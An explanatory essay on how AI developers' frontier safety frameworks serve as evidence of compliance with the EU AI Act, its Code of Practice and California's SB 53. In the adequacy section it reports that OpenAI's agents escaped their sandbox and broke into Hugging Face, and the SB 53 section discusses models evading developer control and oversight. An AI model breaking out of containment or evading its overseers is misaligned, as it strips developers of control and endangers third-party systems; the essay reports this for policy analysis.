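# Company frontier safety frameworks as evidence of compliance with legal duties to assess AI risk

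## Company safety frameworks and the legal question

Developers of the most capable AI models publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has one. Examples include Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Companies wrote the earliest frameworks before any law required them. The European Union and several US states have since passed laws that require developers to assess and reduce severe risks, or to publish a framework and follow it.

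A regulator may ask a developer to prove that it has assessed and reduced the severe risks of its newest model. The developer can hand over its existing safety framework, which is often long and careful. The framework describes how the company intends to behave, but it does not show whether anyone tested this model properly or whether the safeguards would stop someone determined to get past them.

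### Tests, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so lawmakers use the amount of training computation as a rough proxy. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, the EU currently treats models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations as posing "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

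A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something seriously harmful, or help a person do it. The test may be a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a score at the end. It may be red teaming, where experts try to draw harmful behaviour out of the model, or an uplift study, which compares how well people manage a task with the model's help and without it. A capability threshold is a level of ability that the company describes in advance and at which it promises to act differently. Safeguards are what it then puts in place: filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may use the model, protection of the model's weights. (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who has them can run the model with none of the company's filters.)

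In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe the link between thresholds and safeguards as an "if-then" relationship: if a measure of risk reaches a set level, then a measure of the safeguards must reach a matching level. They add that the company should have a risk model that explains why those safeguards keep the remaining risk below what it will tolerate, and that it should stop development or deployment if it cannot bring the safeguards to the required level.

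Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains a fairly clear example. If a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, then Anthropic will maintain or improve a package of protections it calls ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The package includes classifiers (programs that screen what goes into and comes out of the model), access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the screening, red teaming and bug bounties to find jailbreaks (ways of talking a model out of its restrictions), and a number of security controls.

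Anthropic's standard for whether the package is enough is that a developer should be able to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using the product or by stealing the weights. But this standard appears in the table's column of recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot "unilaterally and unconditionally" commit to following that column. It expects to meet this standard continuously but declines to guarantee it because attackers keep adapting. Its binding commitment is narrower than the table suggests at first glance, and covers only the list of protections, whose details the company may change as long as they stay equally robust.

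Such thresholds do have effects. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had never put a model at that level before, and the designation required it, under its own policy, to apply stronger safeguards. However, OpenAI both ran the assessment and decided the level.

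### Where the frameworks came from

METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, introduced the idea of frontier safety policies in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic released the first such policy on 19 September of that year. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the original design. The policy defined capability levels, set required protections for each, and committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a test version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind announced its own framework on 17 May 2024 in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024).

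That same month, at the AI Seoul Summit, a group of AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary pledge to publish frameworks of this kind. Google DeepMind (2025) called the pledge an important step towards common standards. By 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to Stelling and colleagues. GovAI names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act as laws for which company frameworks served as a foundation. This history partly explains why a developer might assume that its existing policy already satisfies the law, since legislators drew on similar policies.

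A legal duty applies to a particular model on a particular date, so it matters which version of a company's framework is used as evidence. The policy on a company's website in November may not show what the company had promised when it released a model in March. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then amended it four times, most recently with version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. Google published version 3.1 of its framework on 17 April 2026. OpenAI's version 2 dates from 15 April 2025, but Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it, so anyone relying on version 2 should check whether it has been replaced.

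### Three kinds of document

Discussions of compliance tend to run together three kinds of document that have different authors' purposes behind them and different readers.

A voluntary framework is the company's own policy, so the company can define its terms as it likes. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in a plain sense, to mean things like existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and leaves statutory definitions such as California's to separate compliance documents. Anthropic also writes that the policy "may serve some regulatory requirements" but "is not designed to be comprehensive", which is a fairly direct warning against relying on it alone to satisfy a regulator.

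A legally required framework covers the topics that a statute or code prescribes. California requires a "frontier AI framework". In the EU, a company that signs the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, must write a "Safety and Security Framework" and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's frontier AI framework for California and the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework for the EU. When it published the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

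The two OpenAI documents overlap only partly. The Preparedness Framework tracks three areas of capability. The Frontier Governance Framework covers four categories of risk, including harmful manipulation, the use of a model to distort people's behaviour on a large scale, such as in an election. Every signatory of the Code has to assess that risk. OpenAI also notes that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computation. A regulator who received the voluntary Preparedness Framework instead of the required Frontier Governance Framework could therefore be reading about different models and different harms.

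A framework sets out a company's general procedures, and a Model Report broadly records how the company applied them to one model. CSET explains that, under the Code, the company must use the report to justify in detail why it judged the model's systemic risks acceptable, and to document how it identified, analysed and reduced them. OpenAI treats its Model Reports as the "transparency reports" that California requires. Some company documents don't fit this scheme well. For example, Anthropic's Risk Reports come out every three to six months and cover all of its publicly deployed models together.

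### Three kinds of duty

The laws also impose duties of different sorts, and the same framework is worth more as evidence for some of them than for others.

California's SB 53, for example, imposes a duty to disclose by requiring large developers to publish a frontier AI framework. The document on a company's website is almost all the evidence needed to show compliance with that requirement, because a regulator only has to check that it has the contents the statute lists.

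Showing compliance with a duty to carry out a procedure requires evidence beyond a safety framework. For example, Article 55(1) of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to perform model evaluations. A framework can show that a company planned its evaluations sensibly, but the company needs dated test records and results to show that it ran them. Preferably, it should also have some evidence that the people who approved the release saw those results beforehand.

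The same article also requires developers to achieve outcomes, namely mitigating systemic risks and ensuring the cyber and physical security of their models. A company could follow every step of its security plan and still have a poor outcome if someone stole its model weights. No developer can eliminate risk, and the Code's target is an acceptable level of it. CSET points out that developers decide what level is acceptable, though they must define it in advance so that they cannot change the threshold just before a launch.

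Legal provisions often combine more than one kind of duty. The AI Act's requirement to track and report serious incidents is part procedure and part disclosure. SB 53 begins with disclosure but also exposes a company to fines for violating its own framework, so the procedures the company chose to describe become close to legal obligations. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation remains legally unclear.

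### Existence, adequacy and adherence

A company may offer its framework to prove any of three things: that it has a policy of the required kind (existence), that following the policy would keep risk at an acceptable level (adequacy), or that it does follow the policy (adherence).

It is usually easy to check that a company has a safety framework, at least in California, where the document has to be public. In Europe, the full text goes to the AI Office. CSET observes that signatories have to publish a summary only under limited conditions, so outsiders may have to rely on the regulator to confirm that a framework exists.

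Adequacy is much harder to assess, because a reader can find a safeguard in a framework without knowing whether it works. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, included sandboxing, which means running models in sealed-off computing environments with restricted outgoing connections. Someone checking the framework against a list of required safeguards would have marked sandboxing as present. Less than two months after publication, in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the incident showed why it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It has since cut its training systems off from the internet and introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable.

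Studies that compare frameworks have the same limit. Stelling and colleagues assessed twelve companies' documents against 65 criteria, but they acknowledge that they scored the presence of commitments, not their quality. They also concluded that vague wording makes it difficult to judge whether planned responses are adequate or whether a company has kept its commitments. Companies review their own frameworks too, which is useful but not independent. OpenAI, for example, promises to assess its framework's adequacy at least once a year, and to produce a remediation plan if it finds that it has failed to adhere to the framework for the purposes of the EU Code.

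At least one company has published a detailed review of its adherence to its own framework. Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026) still includes a 2024 review of how well it followed the first version. Anthropic had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as taking the best of several attempts. In one area, the evaluations were not explicitly designed to establish the safety margin mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk, and none of them looks alarming.

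Anthropic responded to its late evaluations by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six in its new policy, on the ground that hurried testing produces worse results. That may well be right, but a delay that broke the old rule would comfortably satisfy the new one. A company can therefore improve its record of adherence by relaxing its policy, and that record would not show whether the relaxed policy was still adequate to keep risk acceptable. Anthropic's current policy provides for a third-party review roughly once a year, which by Anthropic's own description will "focus on procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes".

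Adherence also depends on who decides that a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic has a threshold for models that automate AI research, and one way to meet it is for AI capabilities to advance twice as fast as before, with automation plausibly a substantial cause. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic told US securities regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, in the system card (the safety document released with a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the statement to regulators is about the direction of the company's research. That seems fair, but a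 regulator who had only the system card would have missed the more important statement.

Five days before the filing, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the automated-research threshold counts as met "if we determine" that the conditions hold, and "we" is Anthropic. If an outside reviewer with METR's kind of access correctly concluded that a model had crossed that threshold and Anthropic disagreed, there might still be no breach of the policy to report.

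## What the EU AI Act requires and what following its Code of Practice proves

A developer can follow its own safety framework and still breach the EU AI Act, because the duties in Article 55 apply regardless of what the framework contains. In Europe, a company's framework therefore matters mainly as evidence that it has met those duties. The weight of that evidence depends partly on what the Act allows a company to rely on, and people often overestimate the legal force of the Code of Practice.

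### Which models the Act covers

Under Article 51, a general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP). The European Commission can also decide to place a model in the class, for example after an alert from its scientific panel.

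The European Commission (2025) explains how to count FLOP in its guidelines of 18 July 2025. For a common type of large language model, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would therefore take about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and the presumption would apply. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% in these estimates, which would not change the result here.

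When a company counts the computation used to train a model, it must include what it spent generating private synthetic training data, even data it threw away. But if it trains a small model to imitate a larger one, which is called distillation, it does not have to count the computation that went into training the larger model. A distilled model could therefore be more capable than one would expect from its FLOP count, and the Commission might have to bring such a model into the class by its own decision.

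A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets the threshold or will meet it. Under the guidelines, companies should make the estimate before the main training run starts, because they plan their computing budgets in advance. The company can argue in its notification that the model does not match the most advanced ones and so does not belong in the class. The Act's exemptions for open-source models do not cover those with systemic risk.

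Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, which runs from a model's developer to the products other companies build on the model. A framework that dealt only with biological weapons and cyberattacks would therefore cover only part of this definition.

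### The four duties and when they apply

Article 55(1) gives the developer of such a model four duties. It must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find its weaknesses. It must assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level and their sources. It must track, document and report serious incidents. It must also provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

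The requirement to have a framework comes from the Code of Practice, not from these duties. A company without a framework could in theory comply with Article 55 if it had done the required work and kept records of it.

The duties also begin before a model is released. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the developer later does to the model. Developers must assess risk throughout, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. A framework that applied only when a model was ready for release would not cover training or any use of the model inside the company before release.

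All four duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Under the guidelines, the duties were binding even during the year without enforcement. A company that released a new model in October 2025 therefore had to meet all four immediately, although the Commission could not yet fine it for failing to do so.

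According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and gave businesses more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems. It did not amend Articles 51 to 55 of the Act, so frontier developers got no extra time to meet their duties under those articles.

### Whether the Code gives a presumption of conformity

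Article 55(2) lets a company show compliance by relying on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published (Springlex, 2024). A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. Companies that use neither a code nor a standard must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission".

Article 55(2) lets companies rely on a code "to demonstrate compliance", but uses the phrase "presumption of conformity" only in the next sentence, about harmonised standards. That presumption means the regulator must take a company to comply unless someone shows otherwise, and it applies only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The wording does not support the common claim that following the Code also gives a company this presumption. The European Commission reads the article the same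 way, and in its guidelines contrasts the presumption that a standard brings with mere adherence to a code.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, doesn't claim that following the Code creates a presumption of compliance. It describes the Code as a guide for demonstrating compliance, but says that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". That wording doesn't rule out a presumption, because a rebuttable presumption isn't conclusive evidence either. Article 55(2) provides a stronger argument against one, because it mentions both codes and standards but attaches the presumption only to standards.

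Because of this distinction, a company that relies on the Code has to persuade the AI Office that its risk assessment is adequate, and the AI Office may find its case too weak. If the company had a presumption in its favour, the AI Office would have to show what was wrong with the assessment.

In practice the gap is probably smaller than it sounds. The Commission has said that for companies that follow the Code, it will focus on monitoring whether they really do. A company that faithfully follows every measure is therefore unlikely to face the claim that the Code asked too little of it. But the Commission can revise this enforcement policy, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means.

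There is also some confusion over what "approving" a code requires. The original Article 56(6) had two procedures. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed whether a code was adequate, and the Commission could then approve it by a formal act that gave it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Omnibus, in the final text from the Council of the EU (2026), replaced that paragraph and dropped general validity. Under the amended *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code is adequate, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and publishes the result.

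The Act still refers to an "approved" code, both in Article 55(2) and in the European Commission's *Article 53*, a consolidated text that sets out the same options for the duties on documentation and copyright. The Commission's guidelines treat a finding of adequacy as enough, which seems right because Article 56 no longer offers any other form of approval.

The Commission and the Board have endorsed the present Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Their endorsement covers the Code as a whole, not any company's framework. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so two signatories could follow the same Code and produce frameworks of very different strictness. A company may truthfully say that its framework rests on an officially endorsed Code, but a regulator can learn little from the endorsement about whether that framework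 is adequate.

### Where the harmonised standards stand

A standard creates a presumption of compliance only once the European Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first asks one of the recognised European standards bodies (CEN, CENELEC or ETSI) to write the standard, then reviews the result and publishes the reference if the review is positive. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission explained that manufacturers who rely on a standard cited in the Journal are "automatically deemed compliant" with the corresponding law.

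Work on standards for the AI Act has run late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC agreed on exceptional measures to finish a set of standards by the last quarter of 2026, including a small drafting group to complete six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). On 12 July 2026, the two bodies adopted EN 18286, a standard for quality management systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The European Commission starts its own review of a standard only after CEN and CENELEC publish it, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

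Frontier developers would gain little even if all this work finished on time, because it is for a different part of the Act. The European Commission wrote its request to CEN and CENELEC for high-risk AI systems, which include AI used for sensitive purposes such as recruitment. Article 40(2), as reprinted by Springlex (2024), requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay", but for general-purpose models it adds "as applicable", which may allow the Commission to wait. The Commission was apparently delaying standards for these models so that it could test the Code first, according to MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*.

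There appears to be no harmonised standard for Article 55, so a company that claims a presumption of conformity for its frontier model today is probably mistaken. Following EN 18286 might still help a little as evidence, because the guidelines allow the AI Office to consider relevant technical standards when it looks at cybersecurity, accountability and governance.

Article 55(2) allows companies to rely on a code only until a standard for Article 55 arrives, and the guidelines call the Code a "temporary tool". If one does arrive, a company that has organised all its compliance records around the Code's measures may have to map them onto the new standard.

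### What the Code asks for

The Safety and Security chapter contains ten commitments. Commitment 1 requires a signatory to write, follow and update a Safety and Security Framework. Commitments 2 to 4 require it to assess a model's systemic risks by identifying them, analysing each one and deciding whether they are acceptable. Commitment 5 covers safety mitigations, such as filters and limits on access, and Commitment 6 covers security against theft and unauthorised access. Commitment 7 requires the signatory to report to the AI Office on each model. Commitments 8 to 10 cover who in the company is responsible for risk, how the company handles serious incidents, and what further records it keeps and publishes.

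The Code of Practice requires the framework, the model evaluations and the methods for modelling and estimating risk to be "state-of-the-art". It allows a less advanced method where that method can conclusively rule out a systemic risk (Samwald et al.). Since the state of the art moves, a framework that met the Code's requirements in 2025 could fall short of them in 2027 even if neither the framework nor the law had changed.

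#### Writing the framework and handing it over

Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe in broad terms the processes the company uses or plans to use to assess and reduce systemic risk. The company must also describe and justify the trigger points at which it will run extra, lighter tests during a model's life. It must explain how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers (levels of capability that call for stronger safeguards), and roughly which safeguards it would need at each tier.

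The measure also requires the company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it expects to have a model that goes beyond the highest tier any of its models has reached. For example, if its best model has reached the second of four tiers for cyberattacks, the company must say roughly when it expects one to reach the third. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, but the company must give its assumptions. The framework must also explain whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to proceed with a model, who inside the company is responsible for which risks, and how the company will update the document.

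These steps have deadlines. Suppose a company that has no framework yet estimates on 1 March 2027 that a planned training run will exceed 10^25 FLOP. It has until 15 March to notify the Commission. If it notifies on that day, it must confirm its framework by 12 April, four weeks later. It must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before putting the model on the market, though this second deadline will rarely matter for a model still in training. If it confirms the framework on 12 April, Measure 1.4 requires it to give the AI Office access to the full, unredacted text within five business days, by 19 April.

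In this example, the AI Office may receive the framework while the model is still in training, before anyone can test the finished version.

#### Carrying it out

Measure 1.2 requires the signatory to carry out the plan. It must keep running lighter tests, which may be automated, while a model is in development and after its release. It might test the model after a set amount of training computation, at a new stage of development, or when more people get access. It must also monitor the model once it is on the market and take serious incidents into account. If the tests, monitoring or incidents give cause for concern, it must widen the assessment or run a full one.

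The company must complete a full risk assessment before it puts the model on the market. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it must add safeguards and repeat the process, starting with identifying the risks. For example, if tests show that a model can find and exploit unknown software flaws, and the company decides that the risk is too high for general release, it might restrict the most dangerous functions to vetted users and add monitoring. It must then reassess the model with those measures in place, and may release it only if it finds the risks acceptable. It can reuse parts of earlier assessments that still fit the model.

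The Model Report contains the evidence that this took place. In it, the company must justify its decision to accept the risks and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The company must also include all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how it ran and scored the tests.

The company must also supply at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These let officials read what the model did instead of relying on the score alone. A model might get the same failing score whether it lacked the ability or the testers gave it a broken tool. Five samples may well be too few to spot a problem like a broken tool, but the AI Office can ask for more.

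### A company that has signed

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The Safety and Security chapter is relevant only to the few companies that make the most advanced models, so signing the Code doesn't mean that a company has a model with systemic risk.

Suppose Anthropic releases a new model and the AI Office wants to know how the company has complied with Article 55. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy would supply part of what Measure 1.1 requires, such as thresholds and planned safeguards. To show it had carried out the full assessment under Measure 1.2, Anthropic would need the Model Report and the records behind it. The AI Office could then check those records against the Safety and Security Framework. If the framework promised a test at a certain point in training, the records should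 include a dated result from around that point.

According to the guidelines, the European Commission expects to have more trust in a company that follows the Code, will focus on whether the company keeps to it, and may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out. These benefits all depend on what the company does after it signs. A signatory that released a model without a full assessment would not have followed Measure 1.2, and could hardly cite its signature as evidence that it had assessed the risks.

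Failing to follow a measure in the Code is not automatically a breach of the Act. The Code is voluntary, and companies can prove compliance in other ways. A signatory that skipped a measure could try to do so, but it would have to explain why it departed from a method it had agreed to use. A company could also follow the Code closely and still fail one of the duties in Article 55, because adherence isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

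xAI, the developer of Grok, has signed only the Safety and Security chapter. For the duties in Article 55 this puts it in the same position as a full signatory. For transparency and copyright, the European Commission says that xAI will have to demonstrate compliance through alternative adequate means. The Act doesn't clearly provide for this arrangement. Article 56(7) lets companies whose models pose no systemic risk sign up to the general duties alone, which is close to the opposite of what xAI did. But the Commission has accepted the partial signature, and its guidelines state that a company which opts out of a chapter loses the benefits for that chapter only.

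### A company that has not signed

Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, and it is not on the Commission's list of signatories. It has the same four duties as its competitors for any model with systemic risk, but it has to show by other means that it meets them. Article 55(2) does not prescribe a form for this or define "adequate", and the Commission decides whether the means are adequate.

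Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that hasn't signed the Code has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they ensure compliance with the Act. The Commission suggests doing this with a gap analysis, which compares the company's measures with those in the Code. A company that refused to sign may therefore still end up going through the Code measure by measure.

If Meta offered its voluntary framework as its alternative means of compliance for a new model, it would need much the same records as a signatory to the Code of Practice to show that it had carried out its plans for evaluations, cybersecurity and incident reporting. Meta would not have a standard format for presenting those records.

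Risks that the framework leaves out are a harder problem. For instance, signatories have to assess harmful manipulation, and if Meta's framework did not cover it, the gap analysis would show the omission. Meta could legitimately argue under Article 55 that the Code's list doesn't bind it, because the list is not in the Act itself, and that its model poses no systemic risk of this kind. But Meta would have to support this argument with evidence about the model, and a framework that never mentions the risk can't provide any.

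The Commission warns in its guidelines that companies outside the Code, such as Meta, may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. The Commission presents these requests as a practical need for detail, but they also give companies a fairly strong reason to sign.

For now, the Commission has no obvious way to make Meta follow the Code itself. The Omnibus removed the option of giving a code general validity. Article 56(9) still allows the Commission to impose common rules on developers, but only if a code was not ready by 2 August 2025 or the AI Office finds it inadequate. The Code was finished in time and passed its assessment. Meta can therefore keep refusing to follow it, as long as it can persuade the Commission that what it does instead is adequate.

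## What the laws of California, New York, Illinois and South Korea require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers cannot decline its rules the way Meta declined the EU's Code of Practice, but they write many of those rules themselves. The law lists the topics that a developer's frontier AI framework must cover, leaves most of the content to the developer, and requires the developer to follow what it wrote. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on the same model. In these states, a company's framework is closer to being the legal duty itself than it is in Europe, where the framework is evidence that the company has met a duty written by legislators.

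### Which developers and risks SB 53 covers

As enacted, SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but would not count as a frontier model in California. By the formula in the EU's guidelines, a model with a trillion parameters would cross California's threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SB 53 doesn't mention the computation used to make synthetic training data, which the EU's guidelines count, so a company near the threshold might reach different totals for the two laws.

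Anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers need a framework, so a start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold very little could train a frontier model without one. It would still have to publish a basic report on the model, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large developers, so it is unclear what the start-up would risk by ignoring these duties.

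The law also covers fewer kinds of harm than the EU's. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must have one of three causes:

- The model gives expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
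- The model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

If criminals used a model to plan a cyberattack, directed it throughout and caused $2 billion of damage, the incident might well fall outside this definition, because people were overseeing the model. SB 53 also excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, so a company can't claim this exclusion just because a competitor's model gives the same answers.

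### What a company must publish and send to the state

A large developer must write, implement, comply with and publish a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten topics. It must cover the capability thresholds the company uses to spot a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies as a result, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. It must also explain how the company uses outside assessors, protects the weights of unreleased models and responds to critical safety incidents. The remaining topics are the use of national and international standards, updates to the framework, internal governance, and the risks of the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

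For most of these topics, SB 53 requires a description but sets no minimum standard. A company that rarely uses outside assessors could probably satisfy the requirement on outside assessment by saying so. A company must review its framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

The company must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases each new or substantially modified frontier model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far third parties were involved, and the other steps they took to follow the framework for that model. They can put all this in a system card.

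The summaries are more useful than the framework for checking adherence, because each covers one model on one date. But the company writes them itself, and they are much less detailed than the EU's Model Report. The company can also redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it explains the redactions as far as it safely can and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

SB 53 requires no transparency report for a model that only the company's own staff use. Instead, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer gives the office another reasonable schedule. They are confidential and exempt from the state's public-records law, so outsiders can't compare them with the developer's framework.

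Large developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about how they have carried out their framework or whether they comply with it. This ban and the one on false statements about catastrophic risk exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident, or failing to comply with its own framework. For a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so the total penalty for a long series of missed tests is hard to predict.

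### When meeting a federal standard counts as compliance

SB 53 has a provision a little like the EU's presumption of conformity. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose rules on reporting critical safety incidents are substantially equivalent to California's, or stricter. The document must also be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document, and California will deem it compliant "with this section" to the extent that it does.

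The option to follow a designated federal rule is in section 22757.13, which covers incident reporting. The preceding section, which Public.Law reprints as *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, contains the duties to have a framework, publish transparency reports and avoid false statements, and it has no such option. A developer that reported its incidents under a designated federal rule would still need a California framework and have to follow it. Any breach of the federal rule would also become a violation of California law.

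### A duty to keep one's own promises

Suppose a company's framework allows it to release a model with dangerous biological knowledge as long as its filters block 90% of harmful requests. The EU's AI Office could ask whether 90% is enough, because Article 55 requires the company to mitigate systemic risks whatever its framework permits. Under SB 53, the Attorney General could ask whether the company had published the rule, whether the filters blocked 90%, and whether it had described its tests honestly, but would have no obvious ground for a penalty merely because 90% was far too low.

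SB 53's opening findings state that safety depends partly on developers taking "due care", but the law does not make this an enforceable duty. It leaves duties under other laws in place, so a company that followed a weak framework could still face, for example, a negligence claim from people its model had harmed.

The law largely doesn't cover whether a framework is adequate, so the central question is whether the company followed it. The framework itself can't prove that, because it is the standard against which the Attorney General would measure the company's conduct.

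California arrived at this design partly through political compromise. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill by state senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53. The earlier bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Newsom signed SB 53 only after legislators had softened it to overcome industry resistance, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

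There is also a principled case for SB 53's design. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as a way to generate evidence while AI is changing too fast for fixed rules. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 clearly gives companies that trust, but the checking depends heavily on whether the Attorney General decides to investigate. His office was still building up for that work when the law took effect. In February 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta said he was creating an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026).

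### Whether the law rewards vague promises

Penalizing companies for breaking their own frameworks gives their lawyers a reason to recommend vague wording. Suppose two companies release equally dangerous models after only a quick round of tests. One had promised to run a particular experiment before every release and to hold back any model that scored above a stated level, so it has broken its framework and may have to pay a penalty. The other had promised to "conduct appropriate evaluations and consider the results", and has a good argument that it did.

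The wording of SB 53 supports this argument, since it penalises a company for breaking "its own" framework. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, has said the law basically requires a company to communicate honestly a voluntary safety plan of its choice. Vague wording was also a problem in the voluntary frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

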